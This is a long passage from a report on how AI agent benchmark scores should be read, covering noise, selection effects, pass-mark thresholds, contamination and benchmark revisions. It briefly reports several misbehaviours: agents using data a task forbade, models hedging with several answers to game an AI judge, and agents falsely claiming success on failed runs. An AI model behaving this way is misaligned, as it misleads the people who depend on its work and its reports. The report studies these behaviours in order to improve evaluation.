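Treating the scores as unrelated would give a range of −1.9 to 11.9 points in both cases. The separate intervals for the two scores, about 12% to 21% and 16% to 26%, also overlap in both cases, so overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Readers can do a paired comparison only if the evaluator publishes the result for each task, or at least these four counts.

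Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Wang analysed results from many benchmarks and found that once pairing cancels out the shared difficulty of the tasks, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming questions, two typical models need to be about 11 points apart for a clear result if their scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

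Without repeated runs, you can easily pick the wrong winner. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six combinations of harness and model, with 52 runs of each. When they compared combinations that shared a model, using the average of only three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The combinations were close in quality, as are many neighbours on a leaderboard.

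The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, for agents like theirs on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole suite per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. A gain of 10 points may show up clearly in a single run. These estimates account only for chance variation between runs on those 500 tasks. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a suite needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference that would also hold on other tasks, which is more than most agent benchmarks have.

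Cost is the main reason evaluators don't repeat tests more often. ShellBench has repeated runs, but Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their tests only once because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

Suppose ten agents, each with the same true rate as agent B, 50%, are entered on a leaderboard with one run each on the same 100 tasks. The highest of the ten scores will be about 58% on average. If the top-scoring agent is run again, its expected score is 50%.

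Choosing a leaderboard entry because its score is high favours agents that were lucky, even if each individual measurement was done correctly. This effect is larger when there are more entries and when they are closer in ability. It is small when one agent is far ahead, because that agent would win without luck.

The same thing happens when a developer runs one agent several times and publishes the best result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. Trying many effort levels or harnesses and reporting the highest score has a similar effect, although some of the gain may be real if one setting is better.

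*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports evidence that a benchmark's saved run of a task can be unusually good or unusually bad. Among tasks whose results varied on repetition, the new scores were lower on average where the benchmark had recorded a success and higher where it had recorded a failure.

Choosing the highest score can also favour runs that broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, used data in ways the task did not allow. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but hardly changed the differences between the averages.

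Keeping the best of several attempts is still a sensible way to get useful work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that picking the best rule-abiding result from three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. They picked the best result using one set of flights, then measured it on another set the agents had never seen. A leaderboard could similarly retest its leading agents and publish only the new scores.

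Selection can distort the jump between two model releases in either direction. If the old record was the luckiest of many entries and the new model had only one run, the improvement tends to look smaller than it is. If the developer reports the new model's best run and the old model's average, the improvement tends to look larger.

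## Why a modest gain in ability can multiply the rate

The completion rate can triple from one release to the next when the newer agent's work is only somewhat better, even if the evaluator keeps the tasks, harness and grader the same and runs each agent often enough to average out chance. The rate counts only deliveries that are good enough, so a small improvement raises it a lot when many deliveries fall just short, and hardly at all when few do. An agent's ability, meaning the typical quality of its work before any pass mark is applied, can therefore rise smoothly while its completion rate jumps.

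### Work close to the pass mark

Imagine that someone scores every delivery in a suite for quality, that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that clients accept only work above a fixed mark. If the mark lies *z* standard deviations above the average delivery, then:

completion rate = 1 − Φ(*z*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. When the mark is 1.75 standard deviations above average, clients accept 4% of the deliveries. If every delivery improves by 0.75 standard deviations, they accept 16%, and after another improvement of the same size they accept 40%. The first improvement multiplies the rate by 4 and the second by 2.5. The bell curve is thin at its edge and thick in the middle, so the second improvement moves more deliveries past the mark than the first.

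These figures are close to the best scores on the Remote Labor Index before July 2026 (4.2%), in July (15.8%) and in November (41.3%), so steady gains in quality could have produced jumps this large. The match doesn't prove the model right, because the model can turn any three rates into steps of some size.

The effect doesn't depend on the assumption of a normal curve. If every run on *EverydayBench* scored ten points higher, the pass rate at the 95% mark would more than quadruple, from about 7% to 32%.

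A high pass mark also magnifies the differences between models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments, with a pass mark of 95% on the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol passes 4%. If both models' scores follow bell curves of the same width, Sonnet's average score is only about half a standard deviation higher, although it passes 2.7 times as often.

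### Many requirements in one task

Briefs such as the one for the apartment project list many items, and a client may refuse the work over one bad item. If a task has *n* requirements and the agent meets each with probability *q*, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability *q*ⁿ. With 20 requirements, 90% reliability on each gives a completion rate of 12%, 95% gives 36%, and 98% gives 67%. Going from 90% to 95% raises the average number of requirements met per task only from 18 to 19, but roughly triples the number of completed tasks.

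In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. An agent that misreads the floor plan will get the drawings, the furniture layouts and the 3D model wrong. Suppose an agent still meets 90% of all requirements, but meets 99% of them on the half of the tasks it understands and 81% on the other half. It then completes 42% of the tasks instead of 12%. In the extreme case, where it meets either every requirement of a task or none, it completes 90%. The table shows how the completion rate changes as such agents improve. The middle column keeps the same split of mistakes between the two halves.

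| Requirements met on average | Independent failures | Most failures in half of the tasks | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 42% | 90% |
| 95% | 36% | 52% | 95% |
| 98% | 67% | 71% | 98% |

Correlated failures thus make the completion rate higher to begin with and leave less room for a jump.

There is some evidence that real failures are correlated. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on *Agents' Last Exam*, and about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Such mistakes probably make an agent miss several requirements at once. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research agents, the agents pass 52% to 66% of the checks on average in tasks they fail. That means failing more than one check, unless a task has only two or three, although the paper describes the agents as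 tripping on a single criterion.

The risk of failure can also compound over time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted results on a set of research-engineering tasks. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On a four-hour task, an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds 6% of the time. Doubling the half-life raises this to 25%, and doubling it again raises it to 50%.

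Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as the agent gets further into a task, rather than staying constant. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts. Correlated failures would produce this pattern, because an agent that has misunderstood a task tends to fail early, and one that is still on track after several hours has probably understood it.

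### Tasks of similar difficulty

A suite's rate also jumps when many of its tasks become possible at about the same time. A common way to model this gives each task a difficulty *d* and each agent an ability *a* on the same scale. The chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is two points lower, it succeeds 12% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The completion rate is the average of these chances over all tasks, so it depends on how far apart the difficulties are. Here are two invented suites of five tasks:

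| Agent's ability | All five tasks at difficulty 5 | Difficulties 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 88% | 70% |
| 9 | 98% | 87% |

As ability rises from 3 to 7, the rate climbs 76 points on the suite with equal difficulties and 39 points on the other.

Benchmark makers can unintentionally choose tasks of similar difficulty. If they drop the tasks that current models pass and those that seem hopeless, the remaining tasks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Tasks can also share one obstacle. If most projects in a suite require operating a 3D design program, the first agent that can do so may complete many of them at once.

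The hardest group in *Agents' Last Exam* could behave this way, because most agents complete none of its 38 tasks. But those tasks may still differ widely in difficulty, so the zero scores don't show whether agents will start completing them all at once or one by one.

### Partial scores beside full passes

If these explanations are right, measures that give credit for unfinished work should rise more smoothly than the completion rate. The Remote Labor Index includes one such measure, an Elo rating, which is a relative score computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare two agents' deliveries for the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both were acceptable. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated agent's work is chosen, and the professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000.

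In October 2025, the agents' ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, while their automation rates ranged only from 0.8% to 2.5%. With a 98-point lead, Manus should win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini, excluding ties. Its work was clearly better, but almost all of the difference was in work that clients would have refused.

Conversely, GPT-5 completed twice as many projects through a command line as with a mouse and keyboard, though its ratings in the two harnesses were only about five points apart, or nearly even.

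Mazeika and colleagues take the ratings as a sign of steady progress because newer models generally ranked higher. The evidence is thin, since most of the agents were released within a few months of each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, rated below ChatGPT agent, from July. The ratings also can't replace the automation rate. Manus's rating, 491 points below the professionals', implies that it would beat them about 6% of the time, but it matched or beat them on only 2.5% of projects.

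The Center for AI Safety illustrates the progress in its July 2026 results with examples. One project is to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone. Claude Fable 5's ring is much better than those of earlier models, but its crudely rounded prongs still look unprofessional. In another project, a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models' animation is smoother and follows the voiceover better. Fable 5 still fails both projects, so these improvements don't raise its automation rate.

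Other suites report both an average score and a full-pass rate for the same runs, which allows a more direct test. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) has 97 public tasks in which agents carry out scientific work, such as simulating molecules or analysing chemical measurements, and deliver reports, data, figures and code. An agent passes a task only if its work meets the entire rubric. The table compares a stronger and a weaker model, run in the same harness, on this suite and on the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

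| Suite and agent | Average score | Full passes | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierChallenge*, Apodex 1.1 | 71.8 | 10.3% | about 69 |
| *FrontierChallenge*, Grok 4.6 | 86.6 | 20.6% | about 83 |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, Grok 4.3 | 24.4 | 6.7% | about 19 |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 | 65.7 | 35.8% | about 47 |

Two results fit this explanation. On *FrontierChallenge*, the stronger model's average score is a fifth higher than the weaker model's, but it passes twice as many tasks. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the stronger model's average score is 2.7 times as high and its pass rate is 5.3 times as high.

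Another pair of agents fits this pattern less well. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.5's average score and pass rate on those easy tasks are both 2.8 times GPT-5.4's. All-or-nothing failures would produce this equal growth. GPT-5.4 averaged 57.8 in the OpenClaw harness but 22.8 in Codex, so many of its Codex runs probably went wrong from the start.

The last column also shows that Grok 4.6's failures on *FrontierChallenge* are mostly near misses, so a slightly better agent might turn many of them into passes. In the suite's electrochemistry and environment group, the best average is 94.9, yet no agent passes a task. But that group has only six tasks, and the missing points may be the hardest to earn.

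### Whether the metric creates the jump

Researchers had a similar argument about language models before agents were common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Some models, for example, seemed unable to add long numbers until they reached a certain size.

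Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps result from the choice of metric. An addition problem, for example, counts as correct only if every digit of the answer is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets a five-digit answer right 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77% right. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls gradually, from two to one to a quarter. This calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

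"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. The share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size, while the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. On a larger test, models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got a few answers right.

A benchmark with few tasks can also hide early progress. An agent that completes one freelance project in 500 on average has about a 62% chance of completing none of the 240 in the Remote Labor Index.

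In a review of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. By choosing a suitable metric, they also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

Later work found jumps that a smoother metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, at different points in training. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. A survey,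 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes an experiment in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. Learning began abruptly as the models grew or the share of biographies rose, even when the researchers measured it by loss.

An all-or-nothing metric can therefore produce a jump even when ability rises gradually, though some jumps do reflect sudden gains in ability. A sudden rise in an agent's completion rate is weak evidence of such a gain unless partial scores jump as well.

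Another reply, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), accepts the mathematics but questions the word "mirage". It argues that what a metric means for mastering the task matters as well as whether the metric is continuous. A client who orders a bathroom design pays for a finished one. The pass mark then exists in the market as well as in the benchmark, and an agent that crosses it becomes useful in a way it wasn't before.

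Hong and colleagues expect people to hand tasks over to AI one at a time, as it reaches the full standard on each. Epoch AI has already partly automated the chart-making task that it removed from its tests.

An agent's usefulness can change abruptly as its completion rate rises. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. With a completion rate *R*, trying the agent first saves an average of 10*R* − 1 hours per task, so it saves time only when *R* is above 10%. At 4% the person loses 36 minutes per task, at 16% they save 36 minutes, and at 40% they save three hours.

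Checking an agent's work is hard to skip because the agent's own report of success can be wrong. On *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with the agent claiming that it had completed the work.

This reply is weaker where unfinished work has value, as when a programmer corrects an agent's draft. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, takes the opposite view from *FrontierChallenge*, arguing that pass rates understate what agents can do. Partial results are more informative for predicting the next score, but the completion rate matters more when deciding whether to let an agent do a task unsupervised.

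### Slower gains near 100%, and a fairer scale

The same mechanisms make a high score rise more slowly. In the pass-mark model, three more improvements of 0.75 standard deviations take the rate from 40% to 69%, then 89%, then 98%. The gains shrink because fewer deliveries are left below the mark. On a task with 20 independent requirements, an agent's completion rate rises 24 points when its reliability on each requirement goes from 90% to 95%, but only 9 points when it goes from 99% to 99.5%, although both changes halve its errors. A score that flattens near the top therefore doesn't show that progress has slowed.

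For comparing progress at different levels, log-odds are more suitable than percentages. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

The log-odds are 0 at a completion rate of 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about +2.2 at 90%. The table shows three measures of growth for the pass-mark model, in which every step improves quality by the same amount.

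| Change in completion rate | Percentage points gained | Times higher | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 16% | 12 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 16% to 40% | 24 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 40% to 69% | 29 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 69% to 89% | 20 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 89% to 98% | 8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Progress looks fastest in the middle when measured in percentage points, and fastest at the start when measured by how many times higher the rate is. The five steps are most nearly equal in log-odds, which are also symmetric between successes and failures. A rise from 90% to 95% multiplies successes by only 1.06 but halves failures. It increases the log-odds by 0.75, as much as a rise from 5% to 10%.

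Converting scores to standard deviations of the normal curve would make the steps in this example exactly equal, because the example is based on that curve. If all tasks follow the same logistic curve, log-odds give exactly equal steps instead. Real suites match neither model perfectly, and the two scales usually lead to similar conclusions. Elo ratings are also a form of log-odds, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 Elo points.

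Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and imprecise near both ends. The confidence interval for 6 completed projects out of 240 is about 1.6 units wide, compared with 0.5 for 99 out of 240. A unit also means different things on different suites. In the example of two five-task suites, raising ability from 3 to 7 adds 4 units when the tasks are equally hard, but only 1.7 when they vary in difficulty. Log-odds therefore work best for tracking progress on one suite, and even there they can't correct for a change of harness or grader.

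## Leaked answers, targeted training and revised tests

A completion rate on a benchmark can rise for reasons that apply only to that benchmark. The model may have had access to the answers, its developer may have trained it on very similar tasks, or the benchmark's makers may have changed the tasks without changing the name.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand finished freelance projects, none of them from the Remote Labor Index, and its score on that benchmark rises from 5% to 40%. This model has become better at freelance work. A second developer trains a model on the benchmark's own 240 projects, including the professionals' files, and it also scores 40%. That score isn't evidence that the second model has improved at freelance work, because it may be reproducing files it has seen.

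The second case is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. New tasks can reveal the difference. In this invented example, every model starts at 5% on all three kinds of work:

| What changed | The 240 projects | New freelance projects | Legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved in general | 40% | 40% | 40% |
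| It trained on 1,000 other freelance projects | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| It trained on the 240 projects | 40% | 5% | 5% |

Real cases are less clear-cut. A developer might pick the thousand projects because they resemble the 240, and the model would then improve most on that type of project.

### Answers that models remember

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its 500 tasks come from public software projects, where the programmers' original fixes are also public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, citing contamination and faulty tests (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

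OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

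Memory helps most when a test is unfair. One task's tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 added it after its written reasoning mentioned that the software had gained this setting around that time. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the scores can't be reliably corrected.

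OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited that benchmark too, after the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones make up only 70% of the suite. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. Others require details missing from the description, which a model has to guess or remember. The score doesn't show how much weak tests, guessing and memory each contributed.

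### The same models on new questions

A more direct check is to give the same models new tasks of the same kind. Mercor did this with BrowseComp, a public set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, by adding 100 questions of its own. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives these results:

| Model | Original questions | Mercor's extended version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | −26.2 |
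| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | −28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | −13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | −37.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | −36.1 |

The models' scores are within about 6 points of each other on the original questions and almost 26 points apart on the extended version. Sonnet 5.5 moves from third place to first. Leaked answers could explain these changes, but so could harder questions, which would lower every score and separate models that had similar scores near the top. With only about 100 new questions, chance could also account for some of the changes in rank. Mercor sells new tasks to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that old ones are no longer useful.

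Testing people on both sets would help to separate the two explanations. Epoch AI could make this comparison when it tested models on the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is almost ten years old and widely discussed online, and on its 2026 sequel. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95% of runs at those settings, so the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Measured in log-odds, Astra's win rate rose by about 1.0 and the top players' by about 1.2. If Astra had relied heavily on what it had read about the original game, it should have gained much less than the players.

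### Training on tasks like the test

Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's but aren't taken from it. Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents, also sells training material. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, built by the same network of experts. Other developers make their own training tasks. A post quoted in Backlist's *Agentic benchmarks are riddled with defects* describes how Microsoft builds training environments for its model MAI-Thinking-1 from real software projects, which is also the kind of source SWE-bench uses for its tasks.

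This kind of training can have a large effect. In a June 2026 post listed in Backlist's *@mercor_ai*, Mercor reported that a training method from the company Trajectory Labs had raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%. This rise shows that the model can learn such tasks, but it would take a different test to find out whether the model also got better at other office work.

Training can teach habits as well as knowledge. In the current version of APEX-Agents, the agent often has to search emails and chats to learn how the organisation wants a calculation done. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these messages in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3 did much better when it searched, so training it to check the messages first would probably raise its score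 considerably. That would make it a better office assistant, but the improvement would be narrower than a better understanding of finance or law.

The same is true of agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of two leading open models mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. These recordings cover the skill the benchmark tests without containing its answers.

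### How much of each suite is public

Keeping tasks private makes contamination less likely, and the three main suites of professional work differ widely in how far they do so:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 10 of 240 (4%) | 220 of 1,320 (17%) | 480 of 480 (100%) |
| Web access during the test | Yes, with some sites blocked | Yes | No |
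| Most obvious leak | Finished projects that are online | Later events that make a task easier | Published tasks and rubrics |

Scale Labs states that official scores for the Remote Labor Index use only the 230 private projects, but the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, not 230. For example, 8.33% is 20 of 240, while the nearest possible score out of 230 is 8.26%. The ten public projects therefore seem to count. Memorising all ten would add at most 4.2 points to a model's score. That is more than the best score in October 2025 (2.5%), but about a tenth of the 41.3% from November 2026.

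Private tasks can still leak. Some of the finished work is on the web because the projects were real jobs. The makers block the sites where they know it appears, but Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may hold copies.

GDPval's private tasks offer less protection against leaked answers than their number suggests, because the original paper's main results come from the 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis also uses only the public tasks in its version of the benchmark. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, so their difficulty can change over time. Hindsight has made roughly 5% of the tasks easier, which can add at most 5 points to a score. Two others may have become harder because they depend on links that no longer work.

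APEX-Agents has become more open over time. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) described 315 tasks, 90 of them public. A month later the suite had 480 tasks, all public. Mercor's download page for the September 2026 version, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, provides all 240 tasks with solutions, and forbids training models on them or collecting them automatically. The ban protects the benchmark only if developers comply and also filter out copies posted elsewhere. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique pieces of text that developers can search for to remove a benchmark from their training data.

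### Linking two versions of a test

A score can also rise because the benchmark's makers have changed the test. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, fixed 31% of the tasks in version 2.0. According to a post quoted by Backlist, every model scored 6 to 12 points higher on the new version, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining 12.1. Comparing an old model's score on version 2.0 with a new model's score on version 2.1 would therefore overstate the improvement between the models.

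Running the same models on both versions, as in this example, is called linking. It makes it possible to estimate a missing score, as in this invented case:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 30% | 50% |
| **New model** | not tested | 70% |

The headline would be a rise from 30% to 70%, but the old model's score rose from 30% to 50% from the revision alone. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.85 to 0, so version 2 is easier by 0.85. The new model's 70% on version 2 is +0.85 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.85 to estimate its score on version 1 gives 0, or 50%. The new model is therefore about 20 points better than the old one on either version.

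This assumes that the revision helps both models equally. If version 1 had a broken tool that only the old model used, the estimate would be wrong. Evaluators should link the two versions using several models of different strengths, and keep the harness and budget the same. A single model can still give a rough idea of a revision's effect. In the leaderboards on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1, so that revision probably changed little.

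Tasks that stay exactly the same can also link two versions of a test, because evaluators can compare old and new models on those tasks alone if they have the result for each one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* has published 1,835 of these per-task results for eight AI systems, along with a logistic model that estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability on one scale. If a later version keeps some of these tasks, their estimated difficulties could link the two versions.

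### APEX-Agents before and after version 1.1

The top score on APEX-Agents was about 30% in February 2026 and 75.5% (plus or minus 4.7) in September. Between these dates, Mercor released version 1.1, which halved the number of tasks and changed the files, tools, instructions and grader.

One reason for the revision was what Mercor calls scattergunning, in which a model gives several answers instead of committing to one. The original AI judge checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response, so a model could pass this way if any of its answers was right. A banker would not hand in two valuations, one based on the mean and the other on the median. The new judge gives no credit for a requirement when the model hedges like this, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20%. The new judge's rate of wrongly rejecting good work is also higher, at 8.0% instead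 of 5.3%.

These changes lower scores, but other revisions raise them. In Mercor's revision, experts checked the tasks three times, kept 80 per field, and added missing information to the files so that each task had one right answer. Mercor also installed software packages that agents had often tried to use. Bennett and colleagues report that scores rose overall and the ranking changed.

The rise from 30% to 75.5% can be split at the revision, using Fable 5's score from July:

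| Comparison | Version | Change in score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | Original for both | 30% to 43.3% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | Original, then 1.1 | 43.3% to 68.6% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.1 for both | 68.6% to 75.5% | 7 |

More than half of the rise comes from the middle comparison, in which both the model and the test changed. Mercor tested Fable 5.1 on both versions, but the leaderboard for the original version shows only the top three entries in each field, and its main measure is an average score that includes partial credit. On that leaderboard, Fable 5.1 scored 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. It was not in the top three for law, so it scored at most 66.5% there and averaged at most 62.5% over the three fields.

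A model's pass rate can't be higher than its average score, because every task it passes counts as 100% in the average. Fable 5.1 therefore passed at most 62.5% of the original tasks. It passed 68.6% on version 1.1, so the revision raised its pass rate by at least 6 points, ignoring chance variation. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5 gives at least 5 points. The true effect is probably much larger, because Fable 5 passed only 43.3% of the original tasks even though its averages were close to Fable 5.1's.

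Comparisons within version 1.1 avoid this problem. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists a later top score of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7 points above Sonnet 5.5. But scores from the same version are comparable only if the settings match. The download page gives a default limit of 250 steps per run. The copy on the distribution site Harbor Hub, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has a limit of 100 steps, which Mercor used for its leaderboard.

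### Three versions of OSWorld

OSWorld, made by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests whether agents can use a desktop computer. It has had one major revision and one replacement, both with similar names:

| | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Tasks | 369 | The same suite, with over 300 fixes | 108 new ones |
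| Typical human time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Best completion rate at launch | 12.2% | 60.8% | 20.6% |

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page gives the launch figure for the original and a human success rate of 72.4%. By 2025, websites had changed, some instructions had proved ambiguous, and some graders were rejecting valid solutions. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the graders, to keep scores comparable, and edited instructions only when necessary. But a review by Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had since changed about 10% more. If the old errors made tasks impossible, fixing them would raise scores even if the models had not improved. Many people still call the revised version "OSWorld", which makes it hard to tell which version a score belongs to.

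The revision probably explains only a small part of the rise from 12.2% to 60.8%. In its discussion of the new results, XLANG Lab reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored only 5%. If the fixes had made the suite much easier, this older model should have scored higher. But one weak model is a poor basis for comparing the two versions, because it may fail most tasks whether or not they contain errors.

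The next drop has a different cause. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports that it fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Both scores are for the same model, so the 63-point gap comes from differences between the tests, not a decline in ability. The gap can't be used to convert other models' scores, because the new tasks are long jobs across several programs, sometimes with new information arriving partway through. Two agents that do equally well on two-minute tasks may differ greatly on these. Epoch AI treats the new suite as a separate benchmark on its *OSWorld 2.0* page.

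Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 add to the confusion. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the points. In Snorkel AI's later table, Claude Opus 5 earned 77.7% of the points and fully completed 44.3% of the tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took the 73% scored by Simular's agent Sai to mean that companies could hand over about three-quarters of such tasks. But the article compares that figure with OpenAI's 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page identifies as a partial score. Sol fully completed 27.3% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's table. Sai's 73% is almost certainly a partial score too, but it is easy to confuse with the 72.6% of tasks that an earlier Simular agent completed on the original OSWorld.

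### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

Outside reviews can help readers judge whether a benchmark is sound enough to use. Epoch AI, which audits benchmarks, gave only one of eight a "Verified" grade in October 2026.

In Epoch's earlier review of OSWorld, one reviewer examined every task and a second checked a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. About 15% of the tasks required only typed commands, and in another 30% an agent could do much of the work with short programs. A higher score could therefore come from better programming rather than better use of the mouse and screen.

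Epoch has also found errors in its own mathematics benchmark, the subject of Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

AI agents are making such audits cheaper. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, a process that relied mostly on AI found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. But reviewers need to see the tasks, so keeping a suite secret to protect it from contamination also makes its errors harder to find. OpenAI could inspect all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whereas outsiders can examine only ten of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects.

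## Comparing figures from different benchmarks

Results from different benchmarks often come in different units. In November 2026, for example, leading results included an automation rate of 41.3%, a rating of 1,866 and a time horizon of about a working week. The table lists the six most common kinds of headline figure:

| Figure | Example | Unit | Reference point | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
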